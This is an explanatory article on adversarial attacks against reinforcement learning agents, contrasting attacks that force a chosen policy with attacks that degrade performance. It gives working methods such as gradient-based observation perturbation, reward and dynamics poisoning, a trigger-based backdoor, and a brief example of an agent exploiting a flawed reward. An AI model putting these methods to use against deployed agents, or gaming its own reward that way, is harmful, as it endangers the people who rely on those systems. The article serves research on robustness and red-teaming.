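# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents: what they are, and the difference between forcing a policy and degrading performance

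## How does a reinforcement learning agent work, and where can someone interfere?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many trials, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers have used this method to play board games and video games, and to control robots, cars and power grids. An adversarial attack on such an agent is, roughly, an attempt to alter what it does. The attacker may want the agent to follow a course of action the attacker has chosen, or may only want it to do its own job badly. In both cases, where an attacker can interfere depends on how the agent works.

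### The agent and its task

Suppose a robot delivering a parcel reaches a fork. The direct road to the customer earns a reward of 10. A second road also reaches the customer but passes a shop the attacker owns, and it earns 9. Driving into a ditch earns 0. If nobody interferes, the robot takes the direct road. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) describe a similar case, in which an adversary steers an autonomous vehicle toward a particular store for profit.

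Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, or as a "partially observable" one when the agent cannot see everything. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), uses the partially observable version. In the courier's case, the state, s, is everything about the world that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, which roads are open and what else is moving. The observation, o, is what the robot receives through its sensors, perhaps a camera frame and a GPS reading. The robot responds with an action, a. The transition function P(s′ | s, a), also called the environment's dynamics, gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step. Many papers write s for both the state and the observation, which causes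 no problem until someone tampers with the sensors and the observation no longer matches the state.

The policy, π, is the rule that picks actions. It gives the probability π(a | o) of taking action a given observation o. Nearly all research on attacks concerns deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network computes the policy and learning means adjusting the network's parameters, or numerical weights.

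An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return adds up the rewards in an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over any randomness in the policy and the world.

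The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from s onward if the agent follows π. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. If the courier's whole episode is the choice at the fork, the Q-values are 10, 9 and 0, and the value of the fork is 10 for a policy that always takes the direct road. Some agents, such as deep Q-networks, learn to estimate the Q-values and take the action with the highest estimate, while others output action probabilities directly.

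### Training and deployment

During training, the agent tries different actions, and the learning algorithm uses those actions and the resulting observations and rewards to update the parameters. A training-time attack happens while the victim (the agent under attack) is still learning. The developers later stop the updates and deploy the agent. A test-time attack happens after that point, against a fixed policy. An agent that keeps learning after deployment is open to both kinds of attack.

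The reward has different roles in training and in use. Schott and colleagues exclude altered reward functions from their study of robustness in use, reasoning that an agent needs the reward function only for training. A deployed courier with a fixed policy would drive the same way if someone deleted its reward function. Developers can still use that function to measure performance, and when researchers report how much an attack reduced the victim's return, they normally mean return calculated from the victim's original rewards.

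Attackers can falsify sensor readings during training as well as at test time, whereas they corrupt rewards or data ("poisoning") mainly during training. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an attack that randomly permutes which state the victim perceives during training. The victim then experiences the wrong transition function and learns a policy suited to it. The attacker doesn't change the real dynamics or need to know the exact transition probabilities.

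### One time step, with the channels marked

A channel is a part of the agent's loop that an attacker can change. One step of the courier's loop passes through all of them:

1. The sensors produce an observation oₜ of the true state sₜ. An attacker on the **observation** channel gives the policy a different observation, o′ₜ. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions man-in-the-middle attacks, where someone intercepts the data between sensor and policy and rewrites it; ordinary measurement error can have a similar effect with no attacker at all.
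2. The network computes an action aₜ from whatever observation it received. An attacker who can write to the **parameters** changes the policy itself.
3. The action goes to the motors. On the **action** channel, the policy outputs one steering angle and the wheels receive another.
4. The world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. An attacker on the **dynamics** channel changes what actions lead to. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the examples of a changed road surface and of a robot whose mass someone has redistributed, so that its usual movements make it lose its balance.
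5. **Other agents** in the same world move as well, and one of them may belong to the attacker.
6. During training, the reward rₜ comes back and the learning algorithm uses it. An attacker on the **reward** channel changes that number.

Published lists of attack targets differ a little. The 2019 taxonomy has only observations, actions and dynamics, while Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count five: environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Schott and colleagues divide the dynamics channel according to whether the attacker alters the state just before the transition, the transition itself, or the resulting state. They also point out that changing an observation or an action in a simulator only requires editing a vector of numbers as it passes between functions, whereas the other perturbations require changes to the environment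 itself. This may partly explain why the observation channel has received so much attention.

It's worth writing out an observation attack in symbols, because people often misread what it does. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, describe one attacked step essentially as follows, where δₜ is the attacker's change:

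o′ₜ = oₜ + δₜ,  aₜ = π(o′ₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The last expression contains the true state sₜ because the attacker has changed only the policy's input, not the robot's actual position. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. The paper named the formal model a state-adversarial Markov decision process, and later work on observation attacks uses it widely.

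Schott and colleagues note that a perturbed observation at step t affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at step t, while a change to the dynamics affects later steps regardless of what the agent decides. An observation attacker therefore has to find an input that makes this particular policy act differently.

An attacker can also interfere by controlling another agent in the environment. This is listed separately because the attacker doesn't need to break into anything and can do harm with moves that the rules allow. To the victim, an opponent looks like part of the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues contrast their model with a two-player game, in which both players see the true state and the opponent's moves change it.

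### Adversarial examples

An attacker can often make a policy choose a different action by changing the agent's observation very slightly. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network assign the wrong label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

Schott and colleagues give the standard formulation. Let f be the network, x the original input and x′ the altered one. The attacker looks for the x′ within a distance ε of x that maximises the difference between f(x) and f(x′), as measured by some function L.

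The usual way to find such an input borrows the calculus of training. To train a network, an algorithm computes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how L would change if each coordinate of the *input* changed slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient ∇ₓL. The fast gradient sign method then moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises L:

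x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

That takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many smaller steps and clips the result back into the permitted range after each. Fan and colleagues use 25 steps of 0.05ε each, a little more than enough to move a coordinate from its true value to the edge of the range.

To apply this to an agent, the attacker replaces the classifier f with the policy π, so that L measures the change in action probabilities. Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir (2017) with showing that deep Q-networks are susceptible, and Huang and colleagues supported this finding the same year. Unlike a misclassified image, which is a single error, an agent's altered action leads to a new state, from which it must act again. Wu and colleagues observe that the effect of an attack may take several steps to show, which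 makes attacks harder to design and evaluate.

### Attack budgets

Zhang and colleagues remark that the problem could become trivial if an attacker could replace any observation with any other. They therefore give each state s a set B(s) of permitted false observations, typically "neighbouring" states such as those within the sensor's error. This is an attack budget, a limit on how much or how often the attacker may change a channel.

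The commonest budget is the L-infinity ball of radius ε:

B(s) = {s̃ : ‖s − s̃‖∞ ≤ ε}

The L-infinity norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute difference in any single coordinate, so a budget of ε lets the attacker change every coordinate, but none by more than ε. Suppose the courier's observation is (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) and ε = 0.05. The attacker may submit (0.55, 0.15, 0.95), but not (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), because the last coordinate has moved by 0.10. Other norms limit different things. L2 limits the straight-line distance between the two observations, and L0 limits how many coordinates change.

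A value of ε means little without its units. Fan and colleagues apply ε to raw sensor coordinates, before any rescaling by the victim. Their budgets run from 0.05 to 0.20 on three simulated robot tasks, from 0.01 to 0.05 on a fourth, and from 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator. Because these budgets are in raw units, the smaller values for driving don't show that the driving attack is the gentlest.

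A budget can also limit how often the adversary attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues in which the adversary may attack only some of the time steps. Distance between observations doesn't apply to attacks on the dynamics, so these need a different measure for the budget. Wu and colleagues describe one attack that uses the statistical divergence between the original and altered dynamics.

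The budget is an assumption about the attacker, and a real attacker may exceed it. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best recent defences can mitigate attacks that stay inside an ε-ball, even when ε is large. That doesn't show whether they can mitigate attacks that go outside it.

### What the attacker knows

The gradient ∇ₓL runs through the victim's network, so an attacker who wants to compute it exactly needs the network. This is the main reason that papers specify a level of access. Yamabe and colleagues define the levels for observation attacks as follows:

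- **White-box:** the attacker knows the policy's architecture and parameters.
- **Black-box:** the attacker sees only the policy's inputs and outputs, which is to say the observations and the resulting actions.
- **No-box:** the attacker sees only the inputs.

Other papers use the term "white-box" more loosely. Schott and colleagues include the training data in white-box knowledge, and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the training algorithm and information about the environment. White-box access is a strong assumption to make about an outside attacker. It is mainly useful for testing, when a developer wants to know the worst that could happen.

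An attacker who lacks the victim's parameters can query the victim with slightly different inputs and estimate the gradient from its outputs. According to Schott and colleagues, this takes hundreds to thousands of queries, while the fast gradient sign method needs a single forward and backward pass. The attacker can also train a substitute policy that imitates the victim and compute adversarial examples on it, though these may not transfer to the victim. A third option is to treat the victim as part of the environment and use reinforcement learning to train a second policy, whose actions are the false observations. This method doesn't need to pass a gradient through the victim. Yamabe and colleagues use it, which lets their attack work even with no-box access.

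Three levels are still rather coarse. Fan and colleagues compare attacks by whether they need the victim's gradients, its critics (the networks that estimate value during training), queries to it, a safety specification, demonstrations, or interaction with a task environment. They count the attack by Yamabe and colleagues as requiring queries, because the victim has to run while the attacker's policy trains, whether or not the attacker sees the victim's actions. Fan and colleagues' own attacker uses 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and practises in a matching environment, without running the victim until the attack begins.

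## What counts as an adversarial attack on a learning agent?

Researchers disagree about basic cases, such as whether a failed attack is still an attack and whether an attack has to be hard to notice. A broad working definition is that an adversarial attack is any protocol intended to alter a learning agent's behaviour. This includes attacks that fail and attacks that are easy to notice.

### Protocol, intent and behaviour

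A protocol is a rule that determines what the attacker changes, based on what the attacker can see. A simple one appears in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021), where the attacker interferes with the reward only when the agent reaches a goal state, and then only with a certain probability. Other rules adapt to the victim. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) describes an attack by Lin and colleagues that compares the victim's best and worst actions in each state and falsifies the observation only where the gap is large enough. The rule can also be a trained policy. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), the attacker trains a second agent to output small changes to add to the victim's motor commands. "Perturbation" would be too narrow a term, since an attacker who simply plays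 against the victim doesn't perturb any of its inputs.

The intent behind an attack is that of whoever set up the protocol. A neural network that produces false observations doesn't need aims of its own, because the relevant intent is that of the person who trained and deployed it. The intent must also be to affect the victim's behaviour. Someone who feeds an agent strange inputs in order to copy its policy doesn't meet this condition, even if the agent acts strangely as a side effect.

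Behaviour could mean what the policy network outputs or what the agent ends up doing. These differ in an attack on the action channel, where the courier's network outputs "left", as it would have without the attack, but the wheels turn right. The wider meaning is more useful, so here behaviour means the whole sequence of states and actions the victim goes through, called its trajectory and written τ. A single odd action is weak evidence of an attack because many agents keep some randomness after training, which, as Behzadan and Munir point out, makes attacks harder to tell from normal operation. An attacker therefore alters the probability of different trajectories.

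Behaviour also has to include what the agent would do in situations that haven't come up yet. Wu and colleagues describe MARNet, an attack that makes teams of cooperating agents perform badly when a planted trigger appears in their environment, but normally until then. If only the behaviour seen so far counted, MARNet wouldn't be an attack until someone used the trigger.

Under this broad definition, cutting the courier's power cable is an adversarial attack because it alters the courier's trajectory. Counting such cases is harmless but uninteresting, and researchers normally exclude them by limiting what the attacker may do.

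### The attacker's problem in symbols

Write ν for a protocol, N for the set of protocols the attacker is able to use, and ν₀ for leaving the agent alone. The attacker's problem is then:

ν* = argmax over ν in N of [ J(ν) − c(ν) ],  where J(ν) = E[ U(τ) | ν ]

U scores a trajectory by the attacker's preferences, J is the average score under protocol ν, and c is the money, effort or risk of discovery the protocol involves. The set N contains the assumptions about which channels the attacker can reach, what it knows and how large its budget is.

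Suppose the attacker wants the courier to pass the shop, so U is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each false GPS reading subtracts 0.1 from the attacker's payoff. One false reading works 60% of the time and five work 90% of the time. The expected payoff is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for one reading, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for five, and 0 for none, so the attacker sends one. The courier's return is not part of this calculation, though it falls from 10 to 9 whenever the attack works. An attacker who wanted to lower the return would choose a different U and keep the rest of the formula the same.

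At test time the victim's policy is fixed, and ν changes the trajectory directly. During training, ν changes which policy the victim learns, and J measures that policy's later behavior, possibly long after the attack has ended.

Some papers fix the attacker's goal and look for the way to reach it at the lowest cost. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who changes rewards or transitions during training until the victim adopts a target policy π†. They search for the best stealthy attack under several measures of cost. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies an attacker who replaces each reward rₜ with rₜ + δₜ to push the learner towards π†, and gives upper bounds on the cost when the attack is feasible. Both papers treat cost as something to calculate, so a high-cost or conspicuous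 attack still counts as an attack, though a poor one.

An attack succeeds if J(ν) is greater than J(ν₀). The definition doesn't require success, but it still needs the baseline ν₀ to exclude ordinary training. A developer's training algorithm is also a protocol intended to alter a learning agent's behaviour, so without a baseline, every reinforcement learning algorithm would be an attack on its own agent. If ν₀ is the agent's loop as its developers set it up, including training, then only departures from that loop count as attacks.

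In practice, attackers often maximise a proxy for what they want. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, set out to lower the scores of agents trained on Atari video games, but they don't include the score in the attack calculation. They change each frame so that the policy puts less weight on the action it currently prefers, assuming that a well-trained policy prefers the right one. Schott and colleagues call such objectives short-term divergence metrics, and contrast them with rewards summed over an episode. An attack can achieve this kind of objective and still barely lower the score. If the courier is pushed off its preferred road, it loses 10 points if it lands in the ditch but only 1 if it takes the road past the shop.

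### Hard cases

Suppose fog distorts the courier's camera image and the courier drives into the ditch. This isn't an attack because nobody intended it, even if an attacker could have submitted exactly the same false image. Schott and colleagues treat the two alike, studying altered observations that may come from an attacker, a broken sensor, or a difference between the simulator and the real world. That makes sense for someone building a robust agent, because the courier ends up in the ditch either way. But an attacker looks for the most damaging image within reach, while the effect of fog is accidental. Wu and colleagues report that when Yamabe and colleagues tried to control agents in robot-manipulation and driving tasks, random perturbations were much less effective than an optimised attack. An agent that copes well with noise may still be easy to attack, so it's useful to distinguish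 attacks from accidental errors.

Now suppose an attacker falsifies the GPS signal and the courier takes the direct road anyway. The working definition counts this as an attack that failed. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (2018) has a formal definition that gives the opposite answer. There, an attack is any perturbation of the observed state that makes the agent's return lower than its learned policy would otherwise earn:

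R(π | attack) < R(π)

Read literally, this counts the fog as an attack but excludes the failed GPS trick. It also makes a success rate meaningless, because every attack succeeds by definition. Whether a protocol is an attack would also depend on the victim, since the same false reading might fool one courier and not another.

Theft of the model's weights isn't an attack in this sense, because the agent goes on behaving as before, though it would count as one in much of the security literature. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list model extraction as a privacy attack. Behzadan and Munir likewise include passive attacks, which only gather information about the agent, alongside active ones, which manipulate its output. Leaving theft out seems reasonable for a definition about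 behaviour, as long as nobody uses the definition as a complete list of security threats. A thief who uses the stolen weights to compute false observations has started an attack, and the theft was preparation for it.

A red-team test, in which developers hire people to attack their own agent, counts as an adversarial attack. The testers wish the agent's owner well, but they intend to change what the agent does during the test, and a hostile attacker could exploit the same vulnerabilities they find. Behzadan and Munir describe the security problem in terms of an adversary with "malicious purposes", which would exclude the testers and nearly every attack in the research literature, since researchers mostly attack agents they trained themselves. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which studies attackers that act in the same environment as the victim, recommends using such attackers to uncover unexpected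 failures even where nobody is hostile.

An agent that exploits a flaw in its own reward function is not necessarily under attack. Behzadan and Munir imagine a vehicle whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by GPS. An attacker who falsifies the GPS signal corrupts the reward, and the vehicle learns to navigate wrongly. If the GPS instead gives bad readings in one car park, the vehicle might learn to sit there collecting reward. The mathematics can be the same in both cases: a true reward function, a corruption of it, and an agent that learns from the result. The second case is not an attack because there is no attacker, but it would be one if someone had deliberately planted the flaw. Vassilev and colleagues similarly exclude from their scope design and implementation flaws that cause failures without adversarial use.

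The most awkward case is a benevolent teacher who changes an agent's rewards to instil a better policy. Rakhsha and colleagues use the name "policy teaching" for their attack, in which the attacker supplies a target policy π† and the method works out how to make the learner adopt it. The method is the same whether or not π† is a good policy. If the teacher is the developer, the changed rewards become part of the baseline and this is ordinary training, but under the definition, an outsider who does the same is an attacker.

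It seems better to let a helpful person count as an adversary, though the word sounds odd, and to say separately whether an attack is authorised or harmful. Requiring malice, or the absence of the developer's permission, would also exclude red-team testers. A learner can't infer its teacher's motives from the reward signal anyway, and a system that lets a well-meaning outsider rewrite its rewards probably lets other outsiders do it too.

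A strong opponent in a game raises its own difficulties, because playing to win already means influencing what the other side does.

### What narrower definitions leave out

Huang and colleagues consider an attacker who makes limited changes to the raw input of a fully trained policy at test time. This scope was sensible for an early experiment, but as a definition it would exclude any attack made during training or through a channel other than the input.

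It also depends on what "small" means, which varies widely in their examples. In one setting, the attack changed each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 and still did serious damage. An ordinary 8-bit image has steps of about 0.004, so storing the altered frame in that format would make it indistinguishable from the original. An attacker would have to alter the numbers after the image had been decoded, which is much harder than putting something in front of the camera. In another setting, the limit applied to the total change across all pixels, so the attacker could concentrate it on just a few. In the game Pong, the most effective change within that limit was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

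The requirement that an attack be small comes from work on image classifiers. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) notes that adversarial images are effective, subtle and often tailored to one network, but that research on adversarial policies normally requires only effectiveness. A subtle adversarial policy would presumably act almost like a normal opponent, but according to the paper, no known related work made this part of the definition. The paper uses "adversarial" for a policy that is good at making the target fail at its intended task. This definition has no size limit, but it again requires the attack to succeed, and it leaves out an attacker who wants something other than failure.

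Several definitions share that last omission. Wu and colleagues require an attack to be stealthy and to keep lowering the agent's long-term return, but their survey includes a counterexample. Hussenot and colleagues changed a deep Q-network's observations in the game Space Invaders to make it follow a policy of their choosing, and its performance rose to near the average of Rainbow, a stronger learning algorithm. This attack fails the survey's criterion because return did not fall, even though the attackers got the agent to do what they wanted.

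Schott and colleagues also write that the general goal of any attack is to reduce performance, even though their list of objectives includes rewards designed for a specific malicious goal, such as making a vehicle crash. Their mathematics is wider than that sentence. The adversary ξ minimises an objective Δ, which can be almost anything, and the developer looks for the policy that earns the highest return against the resulting adversary:

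π* = argmax over π of E[return of π against ξ*],  where ξ* = argmin over ξ of Δ(ξ)

Here the attacker's problem is nested inside the developer's. The adversary is used to train a more robust agent, so it doesn't need a motive, and the formula has no separate term for its costs. The survey also excludes changes to the reward function, and therefore most reward poisoning. Neither omission is a mistake given the survey's purpose, which is robustness in use.

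Another objection to measuring attacks only by lost return is practical. *RAT* (2024), which trains attackers on human preferences about what the victim should be made to do, calls that measure "too generic", particularly for an adversary who wants one specific safety failure. The courier scores 0 for driving into a ditch. If it also scores 0 for never leaving the depot, the two attacks cause the same loss of return, though only the first might injure somebody.

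Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's objective, without using return. For predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast rather than generate text or images), the objectives are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity violation forces the system both to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce predictions that suit the adversary. Both definitions specify "deliberate interference", so they depend on intent, as the working definition does.

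These categories don't fit reinforcement learning neatly. Behzadan and Munir adapted the older security version of them to agents. They class an attack that stops training from converging as a breach of availability and one that teaches a wrong policy as a breach of integrity, but an attacker who only wants low returns might do either. The taxonomy's "energy-latency" attacks, a form of availability attack, are also borderline. The working definition excludes them if the attacker only wants to waste computing power, but includes them if the attacker wants a car's braking decision to arrive too late, because the trajectory then changes as intended.

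The larger gap is in the attacker's capabilities. The taxonomy lists six for attacks on predictive AI: control of training data, control of the model, control of test data, control of source code, query access, and a limit on control over training labels. These suit a system that receives a sample and returns a prediction. None corresponds directly to moving an obstacle into a robot's path or playing against it, because a classifier doesn't move through an environment or face an opponent.

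### Channels and times

The same interference can have different effects depending on when it happens. If an attacker swaps the courier's steering command at test time, the courier goes the wrong way. If the swap happens during training, Behzadan and Munir explain, the recorded experience is wrong too, because the action the agent chose isn't the one that produced the result. The courier may then learn that "left" leads where "right" goes.

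They also list the experience memory, where some learning algorithms store past steps for reuse, as a separate target. An attacker who can write to this memory can falsify stored observations, actions and rewards together, so the table below treats it as a way to attack those channels and doesn't give it its own row.

The table's example for observations during training is an earlier attack that *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) describes to contrast with its own test-time method. Three other entries are weaker evidence. The example of another participant interfering during training is a scenario rather than an experiment, and both examples for parameters come from machine learning in general. Vassilev and colleagues group malicious suppliers with training-stage attacks, but the table puts this example in the right-hand column because a supplier can tamper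 with a model after training.

| Channel | While the victim is learning | After its policy is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The attacker trains a network on an adversarial reward, then alters the learner's observations so that it learns to pursue that reward (*Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*) | The attacker slightly changes each video-game frame before the policy receives it (Huang and colleagues) |
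| Actions | The attacker changes each action the learner takes, to drive it into undesired states (*Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*) | A second agent adds changes to the victim's motor commands until it reaches the attacker's goal (*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*) |
| Rewards | The attacker adds δₜ to each reward to push the learner towards π† (*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*) | None: a fixed policy doesn't use rewards. An agent that keeps learning belongs in the left-hand column |
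| Dynamics | The attacker alters the transition probabilities so that the learner adopts π† (Rakhsha and colleagues) | The attacker rearranges obstacles on a road, one after another, to change an autonomous vehicle's path (Behzadan and Munir) |
| Another agent | Hostile users give misleading feedback to a chatbot that learns from its conversations (*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, as a scenario) | A trained opponent moves in ways that make the victim's policy fail, without touching its inputs (*Adversarial Policies*) |
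| Parameters | One of several parties training a shared model sends malicious updates (Vassilev and colleagues) | A supplier adds malicious code to a finished model (Vassilev and colleagues) |

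## How does forcing a policy differ from degrading performance?

Forcing a policy differs from degrading performance in the quantity the attacker optimises. Both attacks can use the same channel and budget, and much of the same software. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) computed fixed masks to add to the frames of Atari games, and report that such masks can degrade an agent's performance or take control of it.

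### The two objectives

Write π∘ν for the policy the victim actually follows under protocol ν. For attacks on observations, Yamabe and colleagues define it by summing over the false observations ŝ that the attacker might submit:

(π∘ν)(a | s) = Σ over ŝ of ν(ŝ | s) π(a | ŝ)

Suppose the attacker feeds the courier a false GPS reading 80% of the time, and the false reading always makes the courier take the shop road. Then π∘ν takes the shop road with probability 0.8 and the direct road with probability 0.2, although π itself is unchanged. For an attack during training, π∘ν can stand for whatever policy the victim learns.

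The two objectives are then:

- Performance degradation: minimise E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | π∘ν ] over the protocols ν in N
- Coercion: minimise D(π∘ν, π†) over the protocols ν in N

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives the degradation objective, and the coercion objective comes from Yamabe and colleagues. The victim's original rewards, rₜ, don't appear in the coercion objective, so an attacker can pursue coercion without knowing them.

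D is a divergence, a number that is zero when two policies match and grows as they differ. Total variation is the easiest to work out by hand. At a single state it is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, which gives 0.2 for the courier that takes the shop road 80% of the time. Qiaoben and colleagues and *RAT* both train their attacks with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

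KL(π∘ν ‖ π†) = Σ over a of (π∘ν)(a | s) · log[ (π∘ν)(a | s) / π†(a | s) ]

This divergence is infinite if the attacked victim might ever take an action that π† never takes. If π† always takes the shop road, an attack that works 80% of the time and one that never works both score infinity. An attacker who uses KL in this direction therefore needs a target policy that gives every action nonzero probability.

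D also has to combine many states, and small mismatches add up over an episode. If the attacked courier makes the intended choice with probability 0.95 at each of 20 junctions, it completes the intended route only about 36% of the time. *RAT* handles this by learning a weight for each state, so that training concentrates on the states that matter most to the attack. Yamabe and colleagues instead match how often the victim visits each state and takes each action there.

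For coercion during training, a yes-or-no condition can replace the divergence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) defines an attack as successful if the altered rewards make the target policy π† optimal at every stage and state the learner can reach. The victim's own learning algorithm then has to find π†.

### What lost return misses

Take an attacker who owns the shop, so π† always takes the shop road. Here are four things that might happen to the courier at the fork:

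| Effect of the attack | Expected return | Return lost | Total variation from π† |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: always the direct road | 10 | 0% | 1 |
| Always the shop road | 9 | 10% | 0 |
| Shop road half the time, ditch half the time | 4.5 | 55% | 0.5 |
| Always the ditch | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Sending the courier past the shop every time reduces its return by only 10%, even though the shop owner's attack has fully succeeded. An attack that sends the courier past the shop half the time and wrecks it the other half looks more than five times as strong if you measure only lost return. Putting the courier in the ditch every time degrades its performance as much as possible, but brings the shop owner no closer to the target policy π† than doing nothing.

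In slides on their attack, Yamabe and colleagues similarly contrast telling a car to have an accident somehow with telling it which vehicle to hit, by what route and when.

Forcing a policy on the victim can raise its return. Suppose a badly trained courier drives into the ditch on half its trips and takes the direct road on the rest, for an average return of 5. An attacker that forces it onto the shop road raises the average to 9. Something like this happened to the Space Invaders agent, whose score rose while it followed its attackers' policy.

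*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) states that pushing a trained agent towards sub-optimal actions "inevitably" lowers its expected reward. This follows from the paper's assumptions that the agent has learned an optimal policy and that its most likely action is the optimal one. If the courier can also see everything relevant, an attacker who changes only its observations or actions can't raise its expected return, because π∘ν is another policy in the same world and no policy beats the optimal one. But real victims are often far from optimal, and even an optimal victim may lose very little reward.

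The choice of performance measure also matters. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023), the attacker can't see the victim's training reward, which may include extra terms that developers added to speed up learning, so it minimises a surrogate that is 1 if the victim completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. If completing the task means delivering the parcel, the courier scores 1 on both the direct road and the shop road, so the shop owner's attack doesn't change the score.

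An attack can also do harm by seeking more reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns agents that have a task reward and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. Its "Max-Reward" attack alters some agents' observations so that the team chooses actions with a higher predicted task reward. The paper argues that such actions may lie close to safety boundaries, so the safety cost can rise while the reward holds steady. This attack is the opposite of degradation, and it isn't quite coercion because the attacker never specifies a target policy π†, so the two intents don't cover every attack.

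### Degradation as coercion towards the worst policy

Any degradation attack can be rewritten as coercion toward a target policy π†, defined as the lowest-return policy that the attacker could make the victim follow within its budget. The two objectives then have the same solution. This doesn't help much in practice, because finding π† requires solving the degradation problem first.

Qiaoben and colleagues use a version that takes less computation. First, the attacker ignores the budget and trains a policy π⁻ to do as badly as possible, using ordinary reinforcement learning with the sign of the victim's reward flipped. In the courier example, π⁻ drives into the ditch. The attacker then alters each observation, within the budget, to bring the victim's action probabilities as close as possible to those of π⁻.

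A small grid world shows why π⁻ is worth computing. One square gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1, and the best and worst routes both pass through the same square and move right from it. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action stops it from moving right there, which also keeps it from reaching the worst square.

The two-stage method isn't an exact reduction, because the policy closest to π⁻ need not have the lowest return. Suppose the budget allows only two attacks on the courier. One sends it into the ditch 5% of the time and leaves it on the direct road otherwise, for a return of 9.5. The other always sends it past the shop, for a return of 9. The ditch attack is closer to π⁻ in total variation (0.95 against 1), but the shop attack lowers the return more.

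Qiaoben and colleagues prove that the victim's return under attack is at most the return of π⁻ plus error terms, which shrink as the attacked policy approaches π⁻ and as π⁻ approaches the true worst case. The terms for mismatch are divided by (1 − γ) and (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, that multiplies them by 100 and 10,000, so the guarantee is weak unless the match is very close.

The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. The two-stage method produced the lowest average return of all the attacks compared on three of four simulated robot tasks. On the fourth, which uses a running robot called HalfCheetah, it cut the average return from 7,102 to −315, while an attack that trained an adversary to minimise return directly reached −658. This result is consistent with a gap in the reduction but does not prove there is one.

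### Both intents as an attacker's reward

Forcing a policy and degrading performance can also both be reduced to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* starts with a victim trained on a reward r^O and looks for observation changes that make the victim collect a different reward, r^A. Setting r^A = −r^O gives the degradation case.

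The experiment used the video game Pong, where r^O is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent and −1 when it gets past the agent. The attackers' r^A was 1 whenever the ball hit the central fifth of the opponent's line, and 0 otherwise. Eight victims playing normally each collected about 100 of these centre points by chance over 40,000 frames. Under attack, the victims collected centre points about as fast as agents trained from scratch to aim for the centre. Those agents weren't good at winning, so maximising r^A was a different task from maximising r^O.

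To express coercion this way, the attacker needs a reward that is highest when the victim follows π†. If π† always takes one particular action in each state, the attacker can simply give 0 for each step where the victim's action matches π† and −1 for each step where it doesn't. The victim's total is then 0 only if it matches π† in every state it visits.

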